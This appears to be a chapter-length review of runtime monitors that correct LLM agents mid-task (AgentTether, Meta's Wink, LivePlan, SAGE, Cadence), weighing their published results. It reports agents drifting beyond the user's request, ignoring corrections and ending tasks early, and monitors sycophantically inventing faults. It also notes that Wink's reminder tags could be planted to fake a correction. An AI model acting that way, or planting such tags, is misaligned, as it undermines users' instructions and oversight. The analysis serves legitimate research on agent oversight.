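An agent may follow a correction at first and break it later. *AgentTether* measures this in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and banks. After an agent failed a task, the system diagnosed the failure and added instructions, such as not to call a certain tool, at the start of the next attempt. In 173 of these repeat attempts, 99% of agents followed the instructions immediately after receiving them, 71% had not broken any by step 5, and fewer than half remained compliant after step 13. In banking, the longest and most restrictive setting, compliance fell below half at step 8.

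*AgentTether* attributes the decline to the instructions' slipping out of the model's effective attention as the run gets longer. The numbers don't establish this, because the measure counts an agent as non-compliant for good after one violation, and so it can only go down. Between steps 5 and 13, the share of compliant agents that broke an instruction at each step was about

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.50}{0.71}\right)^{1/8} \approx 4\%.$$

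Over the first five steps, the risk per step was at least 6%. It therefore did not grow as the instructions got further back in the context, although this comparison is rough because the runs differed in length. Even a constant risk adds up over a long task, so a single message at the start is not enough.

The system therefore keeps checking the agent during the new attempt, looking for repeated actions, unexpected results and drift from the task after each tool result and text response. If it finds a problem, it adds a correction to the tool result or sends one as a user message. An agent based on Qwen3.7-max had failed 83 banking tasks. Retrying without a diagnosis repaired 22 of them, adding a diagnosis at the start raised this to 39, and corrections during the run raised it to 49.

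The last ten repairs are evidence that reminders during a run can help. But the system already had a diagnosis of the agent's earlier failure, which a monitor watching a first attempt would lack. The repairs also combine corrections placed in tool results with those placed in user messages, so they don't show which placement works better. UPTURN suggests that a user message might have more effect. But a tool result also comes from outside the model's own text, and Jeon and colleagues tested only inline text and user turns, not tool results.

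*AgentTether* also limits how often it sends corrections. After each one, it waits for a "cooldown" period and requires evidence from the run before sending another, and it is meant to stop once the agent has fixed the problem. Without such limits, frequent messages could prevent the agent from exploring reasonable alternatives, or lead it to keep changing something that already works. In the refund run, a second reminder would make sense if the agent opened the unchanged file again. Once the agent has edited the file, it has good reason to reopen it and check the result, but a monitor that only counts how often the file is read would interrupt that check.

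## Wink: corrections for coding agents at Meta

Wink corrects the coding agents that Meta's engineers use at work, whereas *AgentTether* was tested with simulated customers and most of the other experiments used benchmark problems with known answers. Wink's developers reported in February 2026 that they had evaluated it on more than 10,000 real trajectories and tested it on live traffic for 15 days. Everyday work has no known answers to check against, so it is harder to tell whether a correction led to better code.

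### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Wink's developers first examined records of the agents' ordinary runs and found misbehaviour in about 29% of them. They sorted it into three classes, which the refund bug can illustrate.

| Class | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The agent departs from the user's instructions | It fixes the refund and then redesigns the checkout page |
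| Reasoning problem | The agent's reasoning stops leading anywhere, as in a loop | It opens `refunds.py` again and again |
| Tool call failure | The agent uses a tool incorrectly | It runs the tests with an argument the test program doesn't accept |

The classes cover only the most common problems. They also reflect conditions at Meta, where agents work with more than a thousand internal tools, so another company might need different classes.

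### From check to correction

Every few steps (five in one of the tests), the harness sends the recent trajectory to an observer, a second language model. If the observer finds one of the three classes of misbehaviour, it writes a short list of dos and don'ts. The harness inserts this list into the conversation between "system-reminder" tags, and the engineer doesn't see it. The tags are only text, so an outsider who can plant them in something the agent reads might be able to fake a correction.

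In one case, an agent called the command line with the wrong arguments. Wink's message told it to run the `activate.sh` script before the tests, and the tests then ran. This was close to a bottom-out hint, which suits a tool call failure because the agent needs only the right command, and the next result shows whether the advice was correct.

Wink works asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the observer reads. If a check begins after step 5, the agent may take steps 6 and 7 before the observer finishes, and then read the message just before step 8. The checks don't delay the engineer, but Wink's corrections can only be advisory because the step being corrected has already run.

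The delay also varies with the speed of the two models. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Cadence* that messages therefore arrive at unpredictable steps, and a severe mistake can become irreparable before one arrives. *PAUSE* (2026) describes another coding system, SICA, that also has an asynchronous overseer, which can stop the agent as well as send it messages.

### The live A/B test

The best evidence for Wink is the 15-day test, in which Meta compared sessions with Wink to a control group without it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if Wink had no effect.

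| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | From 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative fall of 4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | Down 5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | Down 4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent's running time per session | Down 4.3% | 0.073 |

The first three changes are statistically significant but small. Failed tool calls fell by about one per 450 calls.

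These measures were part of Meta's standard set, and none of them depends on the observer's opinion, so the test avoids the mistake made with the Help Tutor, which was judged by its own rules. The test also counts any harm Wink did, such as sending a message that disrupted a good run. Wink's developers acknowledge that other experiments at Meta may have influenced the results.

None of the four measures shows whether the agent's code was correct. A session can use fewer tokens because the agent finished sooner or because it gave up sooner. Engineers intervened less, which makes the second explanation less likely, since they would presumably step in when an agent quit early. Counting the changes that passed review and stayed in the codebase would be more informative.

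### Detection with and without corrections

In a separate experiment on live traffic, Meta ran the observer in "shadow mode" for a random subset of runs. It still looked for misbehaviour, but the harness sent no corrections. The observer flagged misbehaviour in 18.61% of 3,864 checks in these runs and 15.14% of 4,168 checks in the runs with corrections, a relative fall of about 19%.

A correction can affect only later checks, so the first misbehaviour in a run counts in both groups. This makes a 19% fall fairly impressive. But the observer that triggered the corrections also measured their success, so the rate could fall even if the agents' work didn't improve.

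The reported p-value of 0.00003 is also too low, because the test treats every check as independent. The 8,032 checks came from only 1,470 runs, and an agent that is stuck at one check is likely to be stuck at the next. If all the checks in each run gave the same result, they would provide only as much information as 1,470 independent checks, and the p-value would be about 0.08. Real runs are probably less uniform than that, so the effect is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

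### What the 90% recovery rate measures

The Wink paper also reports that agents recovered from 90.9% of misbehaviours in runs that received a single correction. In runs with several corrections, they recovered from 79.1% of 5,360 misbehaviours. The rate in these runs was 87.9% for tool call failures, 78.5% for specification drift and 73.8% for reasoning problems.

A language model judged each recovery by reading the history before the correction, the correction itself and the next 15 steps (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026, in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*). The agent counted as recovered if the flagged misbehaviour did not return and the agent made clear progress within those steps. Ge and colleagues note that this establishes only local recovery, and that the outcome of the whole task would have to be measured separately.

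The difference matters because agents often make more than one mistake. In the runs that *When to Intervene?* examined, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. A correction can therefore succeed by Wink's measure even though the engineer's task fails.

A more serious problem is that the recovery rate has no comparison group. Some agents would have recovered without a message, and the judge counts them as successes for Wink. The last column below uses unaided recovery rates from other studies to estimate how many recoveries per 100 would be due to Wink if the same rates applied to its agents.

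| Source of the unaided rate | Errors studied | Recovered unaided | Left for Wink to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When to Intervene?* | Errors in web tasks | 32.8% | 58 |
| Ji and colleagues | Stalled or poorly grounded runs on four benchmarks | 33.5% | 57 |
| *When to Intervene?* | Errors in desktop tasks | 54.8% | 36 |
| *LH-Bench* | Errors in turning designs into code | 70.3% | 21 |

The last figure comes from *LH-Bench* (2026), which tested three commercial coding agents. It may be the closest comparison for Wink's tool call failures, since such failures made up 71% of the errors in *LH-Bench*. But its agents did different work, and the studies define errors and recovery differently, so the table gives only a rough range. Unaided recovery also depends on the model. On desktop tasks in *When to Intervene?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet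 4.5 from 65.9%. A monitor's recovery rate could therefore rise after a model upgrade even if its messages no longer helped.

The way Wink's developers divided the runs also raises the 90.9% recovery rate for runs with a single correction. The observer keeps checking after a correction, so an agent that doesn't recover is likely to get a second message, which moves its run into the group with several corrections. Runs with a single correction are therefore partly selected for having recovered. The developers suggest instead that runs with several corrections recover less often because their tasks are more complex, which may also be true. The rate for all runs together must lie between 79.1% and 90.9%.

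False alarms could raise the rate too. If the observer flags an agent that is working normally, the judge may find no misbehaviour and clear progress in the next 15 steps, and count this as a recovery.

The judge's reliability is harder to assess. Wink's developers told the judge to record "not recovered" when the evidence was insufficient, which should make the estimate more conservative. Ji and colleagues had people check Sentry's similar judgments, and the reviewers agreed with 81.8% of them. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two recovery rates would mean little.

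### Why 90% recovery changes sessions by 5%

The recovery rate and the A/B results are not contradictory. Most runs contain no misbehaviour that Wink looks for, so even a very effective correction changes the average session only slightly. Let $s$ be the share of all tokens that agents use in sessions with misbehaviour. If Wink affects only those sessions, it must reduce their token use by

$$r = \frac{0.053}{s}.$$

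If these sessions make up 29% of the total and are no longer than the others, $r$ is about 18%. If they are long enough to use half of all tokens, $r$ is about 11%. Either figure is a useful saving for sessions in which something has gone wrong, but far less than 90%.

Some agents would have corrected themselves without Wink, which probably explains much of the remaining difference, because correcting them saves nothing. Wink also responds to a tool call only after it has failed, so a correction can prevent only later failures. Many failed calls need no correction, because the agent can see what to fix from the tool's error message. In *LH-Bench*, agents recovered from over 85% of errors when the tool gave structured feedback, as a compiler does, but from only 17% when they had to interpret ambiguous signals about configuration. Wink's advice to run `activate.sh` could help in cases like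 the second, because it supplies information the agent is missing.

The 5% reduction in tokens and the 4% fall in interventions are the relevant figures for an engineering manager deciding whether to install such a monitor. At Meta's scale, these reductions are worthwhile if the observer is cheap to run. The 90% figure is more useful for finding where corrections fail, since it at least shows that agents have more trouble recovering from reasoning problems than from failed tool calls.

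### Ignored corrections

Four members of Meta's team read a random sample of trajectories to find out why agents had or hadn't recovered. In 39% of the recoveries, the agent escaped an infinite loop. 26% followed a reminder of the original task with an updated plan, 17% followed an instruction not to do more than the user had asked, and 17% came from supplying the right arguments for a tool.

| Why the agent did not recover | Share of sampled non-recoveries |
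|---|---|
| It ignored the correction | 37% |
| It ended the task too early | 22% |
| The editor, a tool or something similar broke down | 19% |
| It faced a difficult conflict between versions of the code | 11% |
| It misjudged its own state | 11% |

The 37% is a share of the non-recoveries, not of all corrections. If that share is the same however many corrections a run received, agents ignored about 3% of corrections in runs with one correction and 8% in runs with several. Most corrections therefore either had some effect or reached an agent that would have recovered anyway.

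In Wang and colleagues' tests of their own monitor, agents completely ignored the guidance less often, in 2.8% of the failures analysed. In another 39.4%, the agent accepted good guidance but didn't fully carry it out. Wink's label may include some of these partial failures, so Wink's messages weren't necessarily easier to ignore.

Repeating an ignored message may not help, since Jiang and colleagues found that models improved little after the first few rounds of feedback. Wink's developers propose moving from simple nudges to a revised plan when a problem persists. Calling an engineer would probably be better for a broken tool or a difficult version conflict, because the agent may be unable to fix the problem however clear the advice is. Together, these two causes account for 30% of the sampled non-recoveries.

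### Late corrections

Wink's developers noticed that some messages reached agents that had already recovered. This is predictable when the observer checks every few steps and then lets the agent continue. If the observer checks after every fifth step and an error is equally likely at any step, the next check comes two steps after the error on average. If the agent takes $d$ more steps while the observer writes, the message arrives about $2 + d$ steps after the error.

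In *When to Intervene?*, agents that recovered unaided took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents might therefore fix at least half of the errors they can fix themselves before Wink's message arrives. This estimate applies better to single mistakes than to loops, which take several steps to become recognisable. Some recoveries are much slower, the longest taking 78 steps, and a late correction could still save a lot of work in those cases.

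A late message distracts the agent and may send it back to a problem it has already solved. The harness could reduce this risk by checking the agent's latest steps just before delivering the message. For example, if the observer flagged the agent for repeatedly reading `refunds.py` but the agent has since edited the file, the harness should discard the message.

Predicting which agents need help is harder. *When to Intervene?* adapted Wink's analysis of misbehaviour to predict, when an agent made an error, whether it would fail to recover. This method identified 55%, 43% and 17% of the errors that three agent models did not recover from. Asking a language model for a prediction without Wink's categories gave better overall results for all three. Knowing what kind of mistake an agent has made is apparently not enough to tell whether it needs a message.

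### Corrections that led to a question

When Wink corrected specification drift, agents sometimes stopped and asked the user what to do. The developers considered these corrections justified but disliked the extra turns, because the system was meant to let agents work with less supervision.

Whether the agent should interrupt the user with a question depends on the user's request. If the agent has started to redesign the checkout page after fixing the refund, it doesn't need permission to stop. A message such as "The user asked only for the refund fix. Undo the checkout changes and run the refund tests" would correct it. If the user asked it to "clean up refunds", the scope is unclear, and a short question may be better than a large change that the engineer has to reject. The observer could tell the agent which case applies.

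### Wink on other tasks

Ji and colleagues rebuilt Wink to compare it with Sentry, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B as both agent and observer. Its corrections raised the agent's WebShop score from 0.170 to 0.264 and its pass rate on AppWorld's checks from 25.6% to 27.6%. On a set of 50 real software bugs, the success rate fell from 20% to 18%, a difference of one bug.

On Mind2Web Replay, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.37, although Wink sent only seven messages, in six of the 100 tasks. The agent completed far less of those six tasks than it had without Wink, enough to explain the whole drop. The messages seem to have done harm, though six tasks are too few to be sure. With a larger model in both roles, Wink raised the Mind2Web score from 0.55 to 0.58 but made almost no difference on WebShop.

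These results don't undermine the A/B test, because Meta designed Wink around the mistakes of its own coding agents, and a small observer may also diagnose mistakes poorly. But another company can't assume the same design would work as well for its agents.

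## LivePlan: fixed rules decide when, a model decides what

Wink's observer decides in a single call whether an agent is misbehaving and what to tell it. Liu and colleagues think a monitor should keep these two jobs apart. They argue that a language model that has to both diagnose and correct a run has an incentive to find a problem, and may then misdirect an agent that was doing well. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever their prompt takes for granted. In LivePlan, their system for coding agents, fixed rules written in ordinary code determine when the agent needs a message, and a language model called the advisor only writes it.

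This is mostly an argument, but other evidence fits it. In INT-BENCH, GPT-5.2 interrupted at almost the first opportunity, even when told to do so sparingly. Some prompts also push a model towards finding fault. *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (Hayashi, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, in which a model reviews an agent's whole first attempt and writes a plan for a second. The reviewer must say whether the first fix was correct, but must also explain why the new plan is superior and which of the agent's errors it avoids, which would be hard if it had found no errors.

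That incentive doesn't affect rules, which return the same result for the same run and take only milliseconds. But they detect only patterns someone has described in advance, and Wang and colleagues later criticised LivePlan for missing reasoning errors.

### The run as a graph and a string of letters

The rules work on two summaries of the run, both taken from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The first is a graph in which each distinct action is a node and each step adds an arrow from the previous action to the current one. In the refund run, step 4 is an arrow back to the `refunds.py` node, and steps 5 and 6 are arrows from that node to itself. Ordinary code can find such loops without any information about tax. LivePlan adds nodes for the agent's written thoughts, so it can detect repeated reasoning too.

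The second summary is a sequence of phases. The software labels each action as navigation (N), reproduction of the bug (R), patching (P) or validation (V). Writing and running a new test counts as reproduction before the agent edits the application's code and as validation afterwards. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) compared the software's labels for 320 actions with those of two human annotators and found near-perfect agreement. The sequence for the refund run up to step 7 is NNNNNNN.

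LivePlan looks for ten kinds of "drift" in these summaries. Five of them are serious enough for it to discard the proposed action.

| Drift | What the rules detect | Is the action discarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Premature patching | The agent edits code before locating the bug | Yes |
| Skipped patching | It finishes without a patch | Yes |
| Skipped validation | It submits a patch without checking it | Yes |
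| Thought oscillation | It repeats the same reasoning without progress | Yes |
| Action oscillation | It keeps repeating an action or a cycle of actions | Yes |
| Prolonged navigation, reproduction, patching or validation (four drifts) | It spends too many steps in a row in one phase | No |
| Action revisit | It returns to an earlier action | No |

The agent's first return to `refunds.py` therefore counts only as a revisit, and LivePlan allows it and attaches advice. If the agent keeps looping, the drift counts as an action oscillation, and LivePlan discards the next attempt.

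Liu and colleagues set the limit for one phase at seven steps, based on runs without a monitor. In those runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.6 when it failed. Because these averages are close, some successful runs probably exceed the limit too, which is one reason to let the action proceed. Liu, Chen and colleagues give another reason, which is that after a long search it is unclear which step was the mistake, and what the agent has read may still be useful. When an agent loops, by contrast, its latest action is clearly at fault.

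### From a rule to a message

LivePlan checks each proposed step before the tool runs. When a rule detects drift, LivePlan first selects a fixed message for that type of drift. For prolonged navigation, the message gives the agent the option to limit its reading to relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, or start editing if it already knows enough.

If the agent has completed at least five steps since the advisor's last message, the harness also calls the advisor. The advisor reads the task description, the recent steps, the latest advice and the fixed message, which serves as a hint about what is wrong. Its recommended next step then replaces the fixed message. During the five-step cooldown, the agent receives only the fixed message.

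LivePlan discards at most five actions in a row, then lets the next one through so that the run cannot stall. Discarded actions don't count towards the cooldown, so only the first message in a series of discards can come from the advisor. An agent that persists after specific advice therefore gets general advice, whereas a tutor's hints go from general to specific.

LivePlan also lets an agent proceed if it persists long enough, which may explain some of the serious drifts that remained in the tests below. On SWE-bench Pro, 34% of finished runs with LivePlan still contained a drift of the kind it blocks, compared with 56% of runs without it.

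### Four kinds of help compared

SWE-bench Pro is a set of issues from real software projects, and an agent solves one if the project's tests pass after its fix. Liu and colleagues used the 266 Python tasks, so one percentage point is between two and three tasks. They ran each of three agents on these tasks without help and with each of four kinds of help. The "periodic advice" condition stands in for Wink and similar systems, whose code was not available.

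| Help | When the agent gets it | What it contains | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| SAGE | Before a second attempt | A complete plan | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Fixed messages | When a rule fires | General advice about the drift | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Periodic advice | Every five steps | The advisor's next-step advice | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
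| LivePlan | When a rule fires | The advisor's next-step advice, or a fixed message during the cooldown | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

LivePlan did best with every agent. Comparing it with fixed messages is the most direct test of whether specificity helps, because the same rules trigger both. Advice tailored to the task raised scores above those with fixed messages by 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3, 9.5 for Gemini and 3.8 for MiniMax. Some of this gain must come from the advisor's knowledge, because the advisor was a stronger model than the agent, while the fixed messages were written by people who hadn't seen the task.

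The choice of trigger made less difference. LivePlan beat periodic advice, in which the same advisor also wrote next-step recommendations, by 5.3, 2.3 and 3.4 points.

One run that LivePlan rescued shows what tailored advice can add. DeepSeek-V3 had written an incomplete patch for an issue in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. In the run without a monitor, its test scripts failed to start properly, and it kept writing and running new ones until it gave up at step 55. With LivePlan, the rule for prolonged validation fired at step 22, and the advisor told the agent to pause the tests and inspect the main logic again. The fixed message could have alerted it that it was stuck in validation, but not where to look next. After the advice, the agent edited the right code, checked it and submitted a working patch at step 33.

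These results resemble McKendree's with the geometry tutor, where messages about specific gaps in students' knowledge also did more than general ones.

Fixed messages had looked more promising in an earlier test. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried them on 86 tasks in which an agent had repeatedly run into trouble, and the share solved rose by 6.9 to 23.5 points, depending on the model. However, the gain was only about ten tasks, and the scoring was uneven because a task counted as solved without the monitor only if every repeated run had solved it.

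### A plan for a file that doesn't exist

SAGE gave the agents the most detailed help but lowered the scores of two of them. Liu and colleagues found that its plans often contained exact line numbers or code to insert, and that these were often wrong. The instruction in SAGE's prompt to keep the plan at a high level evidently did little to prevent this.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had already fixed an Ansible issue by itself. The reviewer, GPT-5.2-Codex, read the record without knowing that the fix had worked and wrote a new plan, telling the agent to add a class to `lib/ansible/plugins/callback/__init__.py`, a file that does not exist in the project. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended the run without a patch.

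An agent has trouble recovering from a mistake like this because the harness tells it to follow the plan from the start, and because a weaker model cannot easily tell when a stronger one is wrong. Pointing the agent to how Ansible loads its callbacks would have been safer.

When Hayashi and colleagues told GPT-5-mini exactly which code needed changing, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, rose from 58.6% to 64.4%. The rate rose only to 59.0% when they mixed the right location with other plausible ones. A monitor that is unsure which code needs changing may therefore help little by listing several candidates.

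Complete plans sometimes help. SAGE raised Gemini's score by five points in Liu and colleagues' test, and Hayashi and colleagues report gains of 0.4 to 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified with six stronger models, which may be better at noticing a faulty plan. Even there, SAGE rescued 34 runs but spoiled 17. *From Plan to Action* tested much simpler plans on four models. An incomplete plan could lead to worse results than no plan, but repeating the standard plan every five steps improved results.

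Next-step advice limits the damage from an error because the advisor can correct itself a few steps later, but the correction can come too late. In a run with periodic advice, DeepSeek-V3 was fixing an issue in the Open Library project and had the faulty code open at step 10. The advisor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The agent explored for five more steps, and by the time the advisor suggested a patch, the agent had decided to end the run. The fixed message for prolonged navigation would have been safer at step 10 because it lets the agent judge whether it knows enough to start editing.

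### Rescued and spoiled runs

Liu and colleagues also counted the runs that each kind of help rescued or spoiled, compared with the runs without a monitor. The counts below cover tasks on which each method stepped in.

| Help | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 19 rescued, 26 spoiled | 28 rescued, 12 spoiled | 16 rescued, 22 spoiled |
| Fixed messages | 25 rescued, 16 spoiled | 28 rescued, 13 spoiled | 15 rescued, 15 spoiled |
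| Periodic advice | 35 rescued, 16 spoiled | 42 rescued, 11 spoiled | 22 rescued, 17 spoiled |
| LivePlan | 33 rescued, 2 spoiled | 38 rescued, 2 spoiled | 21 rescued, 7 spoiled |

With DeepSeek-V3, periodic advice rescued 35 runs and spoiled 16, a net gain of 19 tasks, while LivePlan rescued 33 and spoiled 2, a net gain of 31. Periodic advice rescued slightly more runs with all three agents, so a designer who counted only rescues would have chosen it over LivePlan, whose whole advantage came from spoiling fewer runs.

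LivePlan may have spoiled fewer runs because it intervened less often than periodic advice. It averaged 2.3 interventions per run with DeepSeek-V3, 3.0 with Gemini and 1.5 with MiniMax, compared with 3.3, 7.4 and 7.4 for periodic advice. But it still called the advisor in most runs, including 83% of MiniMax's, even though MiniMax could solve more than half of the tasks unaided. The rules are much better at limiting messages within a run than at identifying which runs need help.

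Chance accounts for some of the spoiled runs. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 twice without a monitor, the outcome changed on about 16% of the tasks, or roughly 40. If half of those went from solved to unsolved, rerunning the agent without any advice would "spoil" about 20 runs. The table lists only 16 for periodic advice, so that count is poor evidence that the advice did harm. The same variation makes LivePlan's two spoiled runs look more impressive, since its messages must also have saved some runs that would have failed through bad luck.

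Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only tasks on which both unmonitored runs had the same outcome. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of solved tasks.

| Help | DeepSeek-V3 (222 tasks) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (213 tasks) | MiniMax-M2.5 (234 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 19 | 124 |
| SAGE | 37 | 25 | 117 |
| Fixed messages | 45 | 27 | 124 |
| Periodic advice | 53 | 39 | 127 |
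| LivePlan | 60 | 40 | 132 |

LivePlan still leads fixed messages by 15, 13 and 8 tasks, but its lead over periodic advice shrinks to 7, 1 and 5. Since each kind of help had only one run per task, leads that small could easily be due to chance. The selection also slightly favours any help over none, because an agent that has failed a task twice will sometimes solve it on a third try without help.

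So the evidence for tailored advice is fairly good, but the evidence that rules choose better moments than a fixed schedule is weak. Wang and colleagues ran an independent comparison on 300 tasks from another benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and got mixed results. In a harness called Moatless, the agent solved 35.3% of tasks with LivePlan and 30.7% with advice every five steps. In another harness, mini-swe-agent, it solved 26.7% with LivePlan and 34.0% with periodic advice.

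None of these comparisons isolates the effect of separating judging from advising. That would require a condition in which one language model judges the run and a different one writes the advice. When LivePlan replaced the model's judgement with rules, it also sent fewer messages and gained a way to decide which actions to discard.

### Correct advice, half followed

Liu and colleagues read the spoiled runs to see what went wrong. With the other methods, misleading or unhelpful guidance was one of the causes. They conclude that in nearly every spoiled LivePlan run, the advice was correct, judged against the project's own fix, but the agent failed to carry it out.

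In the paper's example, another Ansible issue, MiniMax had been reading code for a long time without editing anything, so LivePlan called the advisor at step 14. The advisor named all five parts of the correct fix and told the agent to begin. The agent made some of the changes but later wrongly decided that one was a mistake, reversed it at step 56, and submitted an incomplete patch. In the run without a monitor, the agent kept reading until step 24 and then wrote a patch that worked.

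Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure to comply, but the timing may have contributed. The unmonitored agent used its extra ten steps to gather the context it needed. The monitored agent received the conclusions without that context, so it had less reason to keep an edit it began to doubt. The learner RM had a similar problem with the LISP tutor, entering the function the tutor named without knowing why it was right. An agent might be more likely to keep its edits if the advice gave the reason for each change or pointed to the code that would confirm it.

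Agents also follow some kinds of correction more readily than others. Among the runs that LivePlan rescued, it eliminated oscillation in 104 of the 128 runs that had it, but eliminated plan violations, such as skipping validation, in only 37 of 72. Liu, Chen and colleagues had seen the same difference with fixed messages. They suggest that agents readily leave a loop when told about it, but are less likely to run another test when they have already judged the task complete.

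Some of the other spoiled runs went wrong before any message arrived. In others, the agent had originally succeeded by luck, with little reading or testing, perhaps because the model had seen the fix in training. On the rerun, a correction confused the agent when it was about to write the right patch. Sometimes the advice distracted the agent with a side issue, such as configuring its environment. Liu and colleagues propose training agents to follow corrections, rewarding them for carrying out the advice over several steps.

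### Stronger agents and stronger advisors

The agents in this study are modest by late 2026 standards. In early tests by Scale Labs, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 23%. By November 2026, according to Morph, a vendor that compiles published scores, the highest score in Scale's standard harness was 61.5%, and the highest reported anywhere was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so the absolute scores need caution. This matters less for comparisons between monitors, which all faced the same tasks.

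MiniMax, the strongest of the three agents, gained the least from LivePlan. Its score rose by 5.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, while DeepSeek-V3's rose by 12.3 and Gemini's by 15.2. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were 5.0, 11.2 and 10.6 points, in the same order. The main reason seems to be that MiniMax had fewer failures left to fix. In all six cases, the gain equaled between 12% and 19% of the share of tasks the agent failed without LivePlan. If that proportion held for an agent that already solves 90% of its tasks, LivePlan would add between one and two points.

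LivePlan might add less when the advisor is no stronger than the agent, because the advisor was always stronger in these tests. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. Liu and colleagues consider a stronger advisor a prerequisite, since any other could offer nothing the agent couldn't work out for itself. An operator might reasonably ask an advisor that can name all five parts of a fix to write the patch too. The argument for limiting it to advice is cost. The advisor added only one to six cents per task, although the total for DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Pro rose from 5 to 15 cents because its runs became longer.

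An operator who already uses the best available model has no stronger advisor to call. SAGE's results suggest that a model can still benefit a little from reviewing its own work, since SAGE gained 0.4 to 4.8 points with the same model as agent and reviewer. But SAGE's reviewer saw a complete first attempt, while LivePlan's advisor has to recommend a next step partway through.

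## Cadence: how often to check and when to discard a step

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan's rules with giving advice every five steps, but tested no other interval. Wang and colleagues varied the interval before they built their monitor, Cadence. This experiment is the most direct test of timing on agents during a task.

### Checks every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps

Wang and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real Python projects. An agent based on GPT-5-mini attempted each issue once without a monitor and solved 145. They then ran the agent on all 300 again with each of four intervals between checks, using GPT-5.2 as the monitor. At each check, GPT-5.2 read the issue and the agent's recent steps and wrote advice, which the harness added to the agent's input. It wrote advice even when the agent was doing well.

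| | Checks every 3 steps | Checks every 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone | 37 (23.87%) | 22 (14.19%) |
| Solved, of the 145 tasks it had solved alone | At least 128 (88.28%) | At least 128 (88.28%) |
| Tokens per task, on tasks it had failed | 0.70 million | 0.49 million |
| Tokens per task, on tasks it had solved | 0.45 million | 0.30 million |

Wang and colleagues conclude that no single interval suits every run. This partly resembles the tutoring finding that the best timing depends on the learner. However, delay can help a capable student learn, whereas checking less often only lowered the cost of the successful runs.

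Some of these outcomes would have changed without a monitor. Wang and colleagues report no second unmonitored run, but when Liu and colleagues repeated theirs, the outcome changed on 12% to 20% of tasks, depending on the agent. At that rate, rerunning these 300 tasks without a monitor would rescue 18 to 30 failed runs and spoil about as many successful ones. Chance could therefore explain the 22 rescues at the longest interval and the 17 or fewer spoiled runs at any interval. It is a poorer explanation for the 15 additional rescues at the shortest interval, because a difference that large between intervals would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

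Rare checks may rescue fewer runs because coding agents often make their decisive error early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. A monitor that checks every 15 steps would often be too late. About 44% of the errors left at least three steps in which the agent could still recover, so a check every three steps is sure to fall within that period. Only about 20% left more than ten steps.

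A well-timed check helps only if the monitor recognises the error. When Zhao and colleagues showed another model the beginnings of runs, it flagged at most 8.7% of failures while the agent could still recover.

### A schedule that reacts to the agent

The experiment grouped runs by whether the agent had solved the task alone, but a monitor doesn't have that information during a first attempt. The interval between checks instead depends on the monitor's latest verdict on the run.

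At each check, the monitor reads the issue, its own recent advice, the steps since the last check and the action the agent now proposes. If the agent is on track or has made only minor mistakes, the monitor gives an advisory correction. If the agent is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse, the monitor gives a replacement correction, which discards the proposed action. The interval $I$ starts at 5 steps and changes after each check:

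$$I \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(I + 2,\ 20) & \text{after an advisory correction} \\ 5 & \text{after a replacement correction} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the monitor gives advice at step 5. The interval grows to 7, so the next check comes at step 12. If the monitor gives advice again, the interval grows to 9 and the next check comes at step 21. If it discards the action at step 21, the interval returns to 5 and the next check comes at step 26. If it gives advice at step 21 instead, the interval grows to 11 and the next check comes at step 32.

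The refund run shows how a lenient verdict can let an agent keep repeating a step. At step 5, the agent proposes to open `refunds.py` for the third time. If the monitor classifies this as a minor lapse, it gives advice and doesn't check again until step 12. An agent that ignores the advice can reread the file six more times before then. If the monitor classifies the agent as stuck, it discards the action and checks again at step 10. But Cadence doesn't check the agent's next proposal, so the agent could propose the same action again and the harness would run it. LivePlan, by contrast, can reject up to five proposals in a row.

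Starting at step 5 does avoid very early interruptions, which can be very harmful. In one of Vasudev and colleagues' tests, intervening at a random 20% of steps lowered an agent's success rate from 57% to 48.3%, and intervening at half of the steps lowered it to 41.7%. Nearly all the harm in their matched runs came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer.

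### Results with two harnesses

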